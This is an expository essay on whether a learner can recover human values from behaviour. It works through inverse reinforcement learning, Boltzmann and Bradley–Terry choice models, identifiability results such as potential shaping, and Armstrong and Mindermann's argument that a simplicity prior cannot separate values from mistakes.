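# Can a general-purpose learner recover human values from behaviour without built-in knowledge of what people value?

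## What recovering values from behaviour would require

Value learning is the problem of building a machine that finds out what people want and then acts on it. For some tasks, such as chess, a programmer can write down the goal by scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that it is much less clear how to score cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. So researchers watch what people do, or ask them to choose between options, and infer the goals that would explain the choices. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since at least the 1970s, and computer scientists took up the idea around 2000. Researchers disagree about how much a machine must know about people before it starts.

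### From behaviour to values and back to action

Suppose Nadia decides every evening whether to cook or order a takeaway. A *state* is everything about her situation that bears on the decision, such as what is in the fridge. An *action* is something she can do in that state, here cook or order. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in each state, or how likely she is to do it. For example, she might cook when the fridge is full and order when it is empty. A *reward function*, the usual formal stand-in for a person's values, gives each outcome a number for how much she wants it.

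Suppose an evening of cooking is worth 1 to her and a takeaway is worth 4, but cooking also leaves a lunch for the next day, worth another 4. *Discounting* shrinks later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each day of delay. With γ = 0.9, cooking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and ordering is worth 4, so she does better to cook. With γ = 0.5, cooking is worth 3 and she does better to order, although she likes every meal as much as before. Researchers write this total as Q(s, a), the discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible.

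The *planner* is whatever turns her reward function into her policy. It includes her reasoning as well as her impatience, habits and slips. To recover her values, an observer watches her on some evenings, estimates her policy, assumes a planner, and works out which reward function that planner would have turned into that policy. The observer then uses that reward function to decide what to do for her in a situation where nobody has watched her.

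An error at one step in this chain carries into the later steps. Suppose Nadia orders takeaway every night because her γ is 0.5, but the observer takes it to be 0.9 and so has to explain the takeaways by her tastes. If the other numbers stay fixed, the observer will conclude that lunch is worth less than about 3.3 to her, and a machine that acts on this estimate will give her lunches too little weight.

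In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the assumption about the planner a behavioural model. They remark that a complete one would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Algorithms use much simpler models, usually some version of "people choose what is best for them, with noise". In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) describes a children's test that shows how wrong this assumption can be. The child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who takes choices at face value has to conclude that three-year-olds want fewer treats.

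### Two formulas for reading choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the behaviour is optimal. This is a strong assumption. If Nadia cooks on ninety-nine evenings and orders takeaway on the hundredth, with everything else the same, an observer who assumes she is optimal must conclude that she values the two options exactly equally.

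Most later work softens it with *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a in the current state, Q(a) is the discounted total from above, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exp(βQ(a)) by the sum of these terms over all available actions gives probabilities that add to 1. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. If the total is 4.6 for cooking and 4 for the alternative, Nadia cooks on about 65% of evenings when β is 1 and about 95% when β is 5.

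*Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, puts this rule inside a Bayesian observer. The observer starts with a probability P(R) for each candidate reward function R, multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of all the actions seen, and combines the two:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

A reward function gains credibility when it makes the observed actions likely. It also keeps whatever head start P(R), the prior, gave it.

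Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached nearly the same choice rule from different assumptions. In the economists' models, people always choose the best option, but which option is best depends partly on a passing taste or circumstance that the observer cannot see, so their choices look random. Bayesian IRL treats the same randomness as error. Nadia's occasional takeaway is therefore something she wanted according to the economists' models, but a mistake according to Bayesian IRL. Both interpretations give the same formula for a single decision, so observing more of her evenings cannot show which is right.

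*Preference learning* infers a reward function from choices between options that an experimenter puts in front of people. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method by which developers tune chatbots: raters compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a score to each answer so as to explain the comparisons. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

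P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With β set to 1, the Boltzmann rule for two options is P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten to every reward therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can thus reveal at most the differences between rewards.

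The formula assumes that scores can represent people's preferences, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Raters also disagree with one another, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling their answers does not recover a neutral human preference. The pooled score also reflects how much weight each person's preferences receive, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and fitted the model.

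### Why every learner starts with assumptions

One comparison from a real data set shows why it is difficult to infer values from behaviour. Liu and colleagues take it from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on the answers of several language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another model gave a longer answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred it. The rule "this person prefers true answers" fits that choice, and so does "this person prefers long answers". The two rules make opposite predictions about a choice between a short true answer and a long false one, and the comparison gives no evidence for either prediction.

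More comparisons would separate these two rules, but would less easily separate someone who wants true answers and is sometimes fooled from someone who wants answers that sound true.

A learner that goes beyond its data therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that logic alone forces no relationship between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not, and the "No Free Lunch" theorems rule out learning without any bias. A preference for simple explanations is the usual candidate for a bias that assumes very little, but it is still an assumption. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the simplicity preference of modern machine learning as a substantive assumption about which models are good, and treats the language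 used to measure simplicity as part of the bias. If that language has a short word for "long" and no word for "true", the hypothesis that the rater likes long answers is simpler than the hypothesis that the rater likes true ones.

Every learner has priors, so the argument is about which ones it needs. A *general prior*, such as a preference for short descriptions or smooth functions, applies to any subject matter. A *content-specific prior* is about a particular subject. When the subject is people, the prior can be about minds or about values. A prior about minds describes how people choose, for instance that they act on their beliefs, discount the future, or pick better options more often than worse ones. A prior about values describes what people want, for instance that children like treats and that nobody enjoys a toothache.

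*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can holds tuna. A preference for simplicity alone seems to favour the anchovy explanation, since it needs no false belief. A learner can consider the tuna explanation only if it has a prior about minds, meaning some notion, built in or acquired, that people act on beliefs and that beliefs can be wrong. To find the tuna explanation more likely, the learner needs something further, which in de Font-Reaulx's example is prior information that Ben hates anchovies.

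Methods said to work "without built-in knowledge" often avoid one kind of prior but rely on another. The observer in *Showing versus Doing* gives all candidate reward functions equal probability, so it favours no particular view of what people want. But it also assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule, which is a strong prior about how they choose. Some methods have a prior that their designers never stated. One of Ng and Russell's early proposals was to pick the reward function under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir later showed this gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with a prior that most rewards are close to zero.

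### What would count as success

The weakest standard is predicting choices. Given enough pairs of states and actions, a learner can meet it by copying the policy, without assuming that the actions serve any purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also predict choices well. Rawat and Rust report that a model Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. But a learner that predicts a person's choices perfectly might still buy things that person doesn't want if asked to do their shopping.

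Identifying the reward function also requires data that single out one reward function, or one class of reward functions that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Good prediction is not evidence that the data do this, because a reward function can be constructed to fit any behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust do so by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Nadia at β = 1, this assigns log 0.65 to cooking, log 0.35 to ordering and nothing to lunch. The Boltzmann rule converts these rewards back into 65% and 35%.

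If her employer starts serving a free lunch that she likes as much as her own, ordering beats cooking by 3 under her real rewards, and she should cook on only about 5% of evenings. The made-up reward function still predicts 65% because it doesn't include lunch.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that a single utility scale leaves out the possibility that some human values cannot be measured against one another. If so, a learner could find the reward function that best fits a person's behaviour and still not have recovered that person's values.

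The most important test of a machine meant to help people is whether it acts well in situations where it has observed no behaviour. The need to do so is also the main reason for learning a reward function and not just a policy. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). But Skalse and Abate prove that, for the usual behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless only in the environment where the learner learned it, with no guarantee of good results in a new one.

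How well preferences learned from behaviour carry over to a new situation depends greatly on how new it is. Google Maps has fitted route preferences to 110 million trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application of IRL, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. New journeys still involve familiar considerations such as traffic, distance and hills. Sotala describes a case where the considerations themselves changed. American law traditionally gave landowners rights to all the space above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress and the Supreme Court limited those rights to a certain height, which probably did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A learner that knew only the old preference, and not the reasons for it, would have had no basis for that judgement.

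A learner does not strictly need to identify a person's reward function fully to act well in new situations, since some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. But learning the person's preferences over familiar outcomes does not guarantee that it will act well in unfamiliar ones. For example, de Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show that preference in his behaviour.

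### The main answers

On the most optimistic view, a learner with only general priors will, given enough behaviour, find both what people want and where they go wrong. The chief obstacle to this view is a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann on the limits of a preference for simplicity. Others hold that the learner needs priors about minds. In support, they can cite the observation in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) that people regularly infer one another's goals from actions and words. Bayesian inverse planning, which *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) contrasts with ordinary IRL, builds in such a prior by treating behaviour as the output of a planner with limited rationality and inferring the intention behind it. A more demanding view is that even a good theory of how people choose leaves open which of their choices are mistakes,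 so the learner must also know something about what people value. Some researchers accept that content-specific priors are necessary but expect a learner to get them from other data, either by estimating people's biases in a separate step, as Shah and colleagues tried in 2019, or from the human writing on which language models train. They can accept every objection to learning values from behaviour alone and still expect a general-purpose learner to succeed.

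## What choices reveal when the decision rule is known

Suppose the learner has an exactly correct model of how people discount future rewards, how noisily they choose and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If it can also observe people indefinitely, it will learn their policy perfectly, but infinitely many reward functions fit any policy. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does next.

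### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell gave the simplest example in 2000. If every outcome is worth zero, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. An observer who assumes only that Nadia's actions are optimal can explain anything she does by supposing that she cares about nothing.

The assumption that Nadia acts optimally is too weak to rule out a zero reward, because it lets her pick one optimal action and ignore others that are just as good. The Boltzmann rule is stricter. If the reward is zero everywhere, it predicts that she cooks on half of her evenings. She cooks on 65% of them, which rules out a zero reward under this rule.

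The scale of the rewards is harder to recover. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged, so optimal behaviour looks the same whether a preference is weak or strong. Boltzmann choices reveal the scale if the observer knows β. For example, doubling Nadia's rewards at β = 1 would raise her cooking from 65% to 77% of evenings. An observer who does not know β cannot recover the scale, because doubling the rewards and halving β would leave her cooking on 65% of evenings.

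*Potential shaping* moves reward around in time. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s. Then replace R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state it enters, and the next step, a day later, subtracts Φ(s′). Discounting shrinks that subtraction to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only −Φ(s) for the starting state s remains, and the person cannot affect it. Q(s, a) therefore falls by Φ(s) for every action, and the gaps between actions stay the same.

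Suppose the problem covers only one of Nadia's evenings and the following day, with γ = 0.9. Her real rewards are 1 for cooking, 4 for a takeaway and 4 for eating the leftover lunch the day after she cooks. If Φ is 4 for a day that begins with a lunch in the fridge and 0 for every other state, the reward for cooking becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the reward for eating the lunch becomes 4 − 4 = 0. Under both sets of rewards, cooking is worth 4.6 in total and the takeaway is worth 4, so she cooks. Someone who watches her evenings therefore cannot tell whether she cooks for the sake of the lunch or because she loves cooking.

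Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a further ambiguity called S′-redistribution. Reward can be moved between the possible outcomes of a single action in any way that keeps the action's average reward the same.

Suppose a button gives cake half the time and nothing otherwise, and a safe alternative is worth 4. The button is worth 5 on average to a cake lover who values cake at 10 and getting nothing at 0. It is also worth 5 to a cake hater who values cake at 0 and getting nothing at 10. The two therefore behave identically, always pressing the button if they choose optimally and pressing it about 73% of the time if they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

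Now the button starts giving cake 90% of the time. Pressing it is worth 9 to the cake lover, who should do so, and 1 to the cake hater, who should take the safe option. Their earlier behaviour doesn't show which of them the machine is helping.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which differences in reward a learner cannot recover under each of the standard behavioural models. If the learner sees Boltzmann-rational choices and knows β, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for the *maximum causal entropy* model, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule in which people allow for the noise in their own later choices. An optimal policy leaves more ambiguity, because even a learner that sees every action tied for best cannot rule out any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal in every state.

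For the two noisy models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, under those conditions, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A machine that wrongly infers that Nadia loves cooking and is indifferent to lunch will serve her as well as one that infers the truth.

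Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose Nadia could also skip dinner, but she cooks every night. The observer learns that she likes cooking best but not whether she would rather have a takeaway or go hungry. According to Skalse and Abate, gaps like this can arise in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They don't matter if a machine can carry out the best policy. But trained systems often fall short of it, and then it matters which inferior policy they end up with. People who choose noisily are easier to read in this respect, because how often they take a worse option shows how much worse it is.

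None of these guarantees holds if the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. After any change to the probabilities of outcomes, however small, two reward functions that both fit the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true after any change to the discount factor, if people's actions affect what happens to them next.

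Suppose the chance of cake rises only slightly, from 50% to 51%. A person who values cake at −95 and getting nothing at 105 also values the old button at 5, but she values the new one at 3 and should switch to the safe option. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and any value one picks, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value.

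This worst-case result relies on extreme numbers. If every outcome is worth between 0 and 10, the button at 51% must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1, and pressing it is right for everyone. At 90%, the same limits allow any value from 1 to 9, so they no longer determine whether pressing it is right.

Potential shaping can lead a machine to the wrong choice when the discount factor changes. Suppose a machine plans for someone with Nadia's tastes and a γ of 0.5. Under her real rewards, cooking is worth 3, so the machine should order a takeaway. If it has learned that cooking is worth 4.6 in itself and lunch is worth nothing, it will cook instead.

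The problem also shows up in experiments. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 study in which Fu and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk from demonstrations. One method they tested, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a program to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner when the program misclassifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. This reward depends on how the ant's body worked during training, and when the researchers disabled two legs, the ant failed completely. They also tested their own method, which fits a shaping term Φ alongside the reward and then discards it. With the remaining reward, the ant learned a new way to crawl.

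Fu and colleagues' proof that their method separates reward from shaping assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the reward depends only on the state. The cake button violates the first assumption, and Nadia's feelings about cooking violate the second.

### The same problem in economics

Economists want reward functions to predict the effects of untried policies. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. Models like this, in which people look ahead and choose repeatedly from a short list of options, are called *dynamic discrete choice* models.

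Hotz and Miller in 1993, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, were among the economists who showed that choices alone do not identify the rewards in these models. In the notation used here, choice probabilities reveal

log(P(a) / P(a′)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

for any two actions a and a′ available in state s. As with the Bradley–Terry formula, only differences show up: Nadia's 65% fits totals of 104.6 and 104 as well as it fits 4.6 and 4.

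In a problem with ten states and three actions, the learner has to find thirty rewards, one for each action in each state. The choice probabilities supply only twenty independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined, matching the one free number per state in potential shaping, Φ(s).

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. If they also know the discount factor and the probabilities of outcomes, they can work out every other reward from the data. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", and Nadia's case shows why. If an economist sets the rewards of the takeaway and the lunch to zero, the data imply that cooking is worth 0.6. Because lunch has no value in this model, the model misses the effect of her employer's free lunch, just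 as the made-up reward function did.

This is consistent with a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, by which potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment when the reward can depend on the state the person arrives in. With such a reward and the earlier Φ, a takeaway followed by a day with a free lunch is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, which is correct. The economist's rewards depend only on the current state and action, so they include an average over the old consequences of ordering, which is wrong once ordering comes with a lunch.

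Some anchoring assumptions are easier to defend. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, studied people who read fiction in instalments. They assumed that a reader who abandons a story gets nothing more from it. This assumption was enough to separate how much readers liked an episode from how much they looked forward to later ones.

Some predictions are also correct even when the rewards are wrong. Suppose a restaurant offers a discount that is worth 1 to Nadia. The totals for cooking and ordering become 4.6 and 5 under her real rewards, and 0.6 and 1 under the economist's anchored rewards. The gap is the same, so both predict that she will cook on about 40% of evenings. Predictions stay correct in this way when a known amount is added to an action's reward, as long as the action's consequences stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021)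 showing that important classes of predictions are robust even when the data do not identify the rewards.

### Data that narrow it down

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the same person in several environments. For the cake button, one set of odds gives one equation in two unknowns, the value of cake and the value of nothing. A second set of odds gives another equation, and together they have a single solution. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can identify the whole reward function up to a constant, provided the reward depends only on the state and the action and the outcome probabilities in the two environments are sufficiently different.

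When data is limited, the size of the difference matters a great deal. At β = 1, if a button gives cake 90% of the time, the cake lover presses it about 99% of the time and the cake hater 5%, so a handful of choices would tell them apart. If the button gives cake 51% of the time, they press it 75% and 71% of the time, and the observer would need hundreds of choices or more. The theorems in this area assume unlimited data, so they don't show this difference in how much data is needed.

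Watching people with different discount rates helps distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In the earlier example, Nadia's real rewards and the version in which she loves cooking predict the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 but different behaviour at γ = 0.5. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. However, it is hard to find people who differ only in patience. If the impatient person also dislikes cooking, the comparison misleads.

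When people compare *trajectories* (whole sequences of states and actions), they can see how things turned out, so their choices give the learner a different kind of information. If a rater compares a film in which the button gives cake with one in which it gives nothing, her preference shows whether she likes cake. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories remove S′-redistribution altogether when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a learner trained on them could handle the 90% button.

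Complete trajectories still leave some potential shaping. An evening of cooking followed by lunch totals 4.6 whether the reward comes from the cooking or from the lunch. To separate these, the rater has to compare fragments. If she compares eating the lunch with nothing happening at all, and prefers the lunch with probability P, then the reward for the lunch is

R = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

At β = 1, a P of about 98% means the lunch has a reward of about 4. In theory, enough such comparisons fully determine the reward of everything that can happen. In practice, it is unclear what "nothing happening at all" would mean to a rater, or whether she could judge the lunch without thinking about the afternoon that follows.

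The formula also depends on the exact pattern of the rater's errors. A rater who never made errors would reveal less. She would always prefer cake to the safe option and the safe option to nothing, but we could not infer from this whether she prefers a 50% chance of cake to the safe option. To reveal that, she would have to compare gambles directly, which would identify her rewards up to scale and some potential shaping.

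Observing more people helps less than one might expect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who are all imperfect, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they can be. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

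Kim and colleagues also show that the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer does enough that nobody has done before and is close enough to optimal. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations of state and action and the newcomer spends half her time on other combinations, being within 0.025 of optimal is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. But a reward function that gives everything the same value fits any demonstrator's behaviour, since everyone is optimal under it. Ng and Russell's problem therefore remains however many demonstrators the learner adds, and Kim and colleagues need further criteria to choose among the rewards that are left.

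### What general priors can and cannot do here

A general prior can do little harm when the planner is known. If people are Boltzmann-rational and the machine stays in the environment where it learned, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one a preference for simplicity selects. Skalse and Abate considered whether the learner's inductive bias would change their results and concluded that it would have very little effect. The bias makes no difference when the remaining rewards are equivalent, and when two of them are far apart, whichever reward the learner chooses must be at least half that distance from one of the two, so no bias can guarantee a good answer.

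In a new environment, the choice of reward function does depend on the prior, and simplicity is a poor basis for that choice. "Cake 10, nothing 0" is as simple as "cake 0, nothing 10". A learner that favours even simpler rewards could ignore the outcomes and record that pressing the button is worth 5. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards cannot depend on the next state, but that restriction assumes that the person does not care whether she gets cake.

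A content-specific prior, such as that most people like cake, would settle the matter immediately. But a learner without one can still find out by changing the odds on the button or asking people to compare the outcomes. It knows what form the ambiguity takes, so it can work out which observations would remove it. This only works because the learner knows how people choose. If it also had to infer that, it could explain a new choice by a new quirk in the person's decision-making, without changing its view of their values.

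## Why simplicity cannot separate values from mistakes

No learner knows exactly how real people choose. The obvious approach is to infer the planner and the reward function together, and choose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

In an essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates the difficulty by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real learners have far less to work with, and he considers it wide open.

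A machine can match an expert by copying them, but to do better it needs a model of the expert's mistakes, so that it knows where to act differently. Suppose a machine helps to run a company whose founder keeps hiring people from his old university. If the habit is a mistake, the machine should hire differently, but if the founder values working with fellow alumni, it should keep hiring them. Both explanations predict the same hires, so developers cannot tell which is right by checking predictions against data, as they normally do to improve a model.

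Christiano grants that a crude model of mistakes is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or setting policy. He thinks that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing human behaviour completely. He also thinks that cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

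### Three readings of a cup of tea

Suppose Nadia chooses between tea and coffee every morning and picks tea 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the difference in reward is

R(tea) − R(coffee) = (1/β) × log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1/β

If β is 1, tea is worth about 1 more to her than coffee. If β is 0.5, it is worth about 2 more. The formula also works for a negative β, which would describe someone who tends to pick whatever she likes less. At β = −1, tea is worth about 1 less than coffee, and a helpful machine should bring her coffee every morning. All three readings would fit a thousand more mornings at 73% equally well.

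The size of β matters when it differs between decisions. Suppose Nadia is alert in the evenings, with a β of 1, and her evening choices show that a five-minute queue lowers an option's value to her by 1.5. Tea is then worth queueing for in the mornings if she is half asleep and her β is 0.5, but not if it is still 1. An observer could test this by offering her a choice in the morning between tea with a queue and coffee without one. She would pick the tea about 38% of the time if her morning β is 1 and about 56% if it is 0.5. But the test works only if she dislikes queues as much in the morning as in the evening, which the observer has to assume.

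No such test can detect the minus sign. If every reward and every β changes sign, their product stays the same in every decision, so Nadia behaves the same way.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They represent a person as a planner p and a reward function R, and call the pair (p, R) *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume the learner already knows the policy perfectly.

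Their opening theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce the policy will do so for some reward function. Watching Nadia in more environments helps an observer who knows her planner, but not one who doesn't, since a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce what she does in all of them.

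In Bayesian terms, the learner needs to know how probable Nadia's behaviour is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The learner cannot infer values from behaviour until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

A cautious machine might hope to find a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can achieve. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. For every policy π,

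max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any R)

Suppose a machine chooses between two drinks one morning, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when it serves a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always serves tea risks this regret. Tossing a coin keeps the average regret to at most 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower average.

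The best policy under −R is the worst one under R, so a policy's regret under R plus its regret under −R always equals the gap between best and worst. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out regret this large, but this is a worst-case bound and does not show that a machine is likely to do so badly.

### What a preference for simplicity adds

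Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner has a prior that favours simple hypotheses, so Armstrong and Mindermann give it one. They measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

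A simplicity prior usually gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. Data normally soon outweigh the prior. But every compatible pair predicts Nadia's behaviour perfectly, so observing her never changes the pairs' relative probabilities. A pair whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's stays about a thousand times less probable.

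Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs they call degenerate. Each fits any policy, but nobody would accept it as an account of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the person's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
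| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person would do |

These degenerate pairs are simple because adding a few instructions to the shortest program for any compatible pair is enough to produce them. Running that program's planner on its reward function gives the policy. The indifferent planner then needs an instruction to output the policy and ignore the input. The greedy pair needs a reward of 1 for matching the policy and a loop that finds the best action. If these instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. The proof doesn't depend on what people are like, so it covers every possible person.

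A similar construction reverses a person's values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to a reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). Writing one pair from the other takes only two minus signs, so their lengths differ by at most c bits. Nadia's tea at β = −1 is an example. A learner that found the correct account of her, including her biases, would also have an almost equally simple account in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

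### What is proved and what is argued

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs come close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that a reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong, is not close to that minimum.

Whether the machine learns the right reward depends heavily on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair could be the shortest of all, and three bits shorter than its negative. It would then be eight times as probable as its negative. A machine that averages over these two would give a weight of 8/9 to R and 1/9 to −R. The average is 7/9 of R, so the machine would rank every policy correctly. But if the reasonable pair is a hundred bits longer than the degenerate ones, its weight is negligible beside theirs, and the machine will act on a reward unrelated to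 what is good for the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence about human error. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong anchoring is in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and so how much the person loses by each decision. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because under the first two nobody ever makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair everybody makes the worst possible choice at every step.

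This shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so any program that reproduces it must be long. Nadia's policy already includes what she pays for chocolate after seeing a high number. For the conjecture to hold, the reasonable pair must be longer than the *shortest* way of producing the policy, and a list of intricate biases does not show that it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the pair contains information that the policy lacks. People differ in what they judge to be rational. In a 1984 study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. So a particular division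 of Nadia's behaviour into wants and mistakes also reflects the judgment of whoever made it.

However, disagreement alone adds little length, since picking one verdict out of a million takes only about 20 bits. The reasonable pair is much longer than the policy only if specifying it requires settling many separate questions that no general principle connects. "Take the shortest pair that fits" is a general principle that can be stated in a few words. If it selected the reasonable pair, which is the point in dispute, that pair would need almost no information beyond the policy.

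The remaining argument for the conjecture is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule to infer values from behaviour without finding one. Economists do have an explicit rule, *revealed preference*, which assumes that people want whatever they choose, but it counts every failure as something the person wanted. This lack of success is some evidence for the conjecture, but nobody has searched through programs in order of length, and people may have missed a rule that exists.

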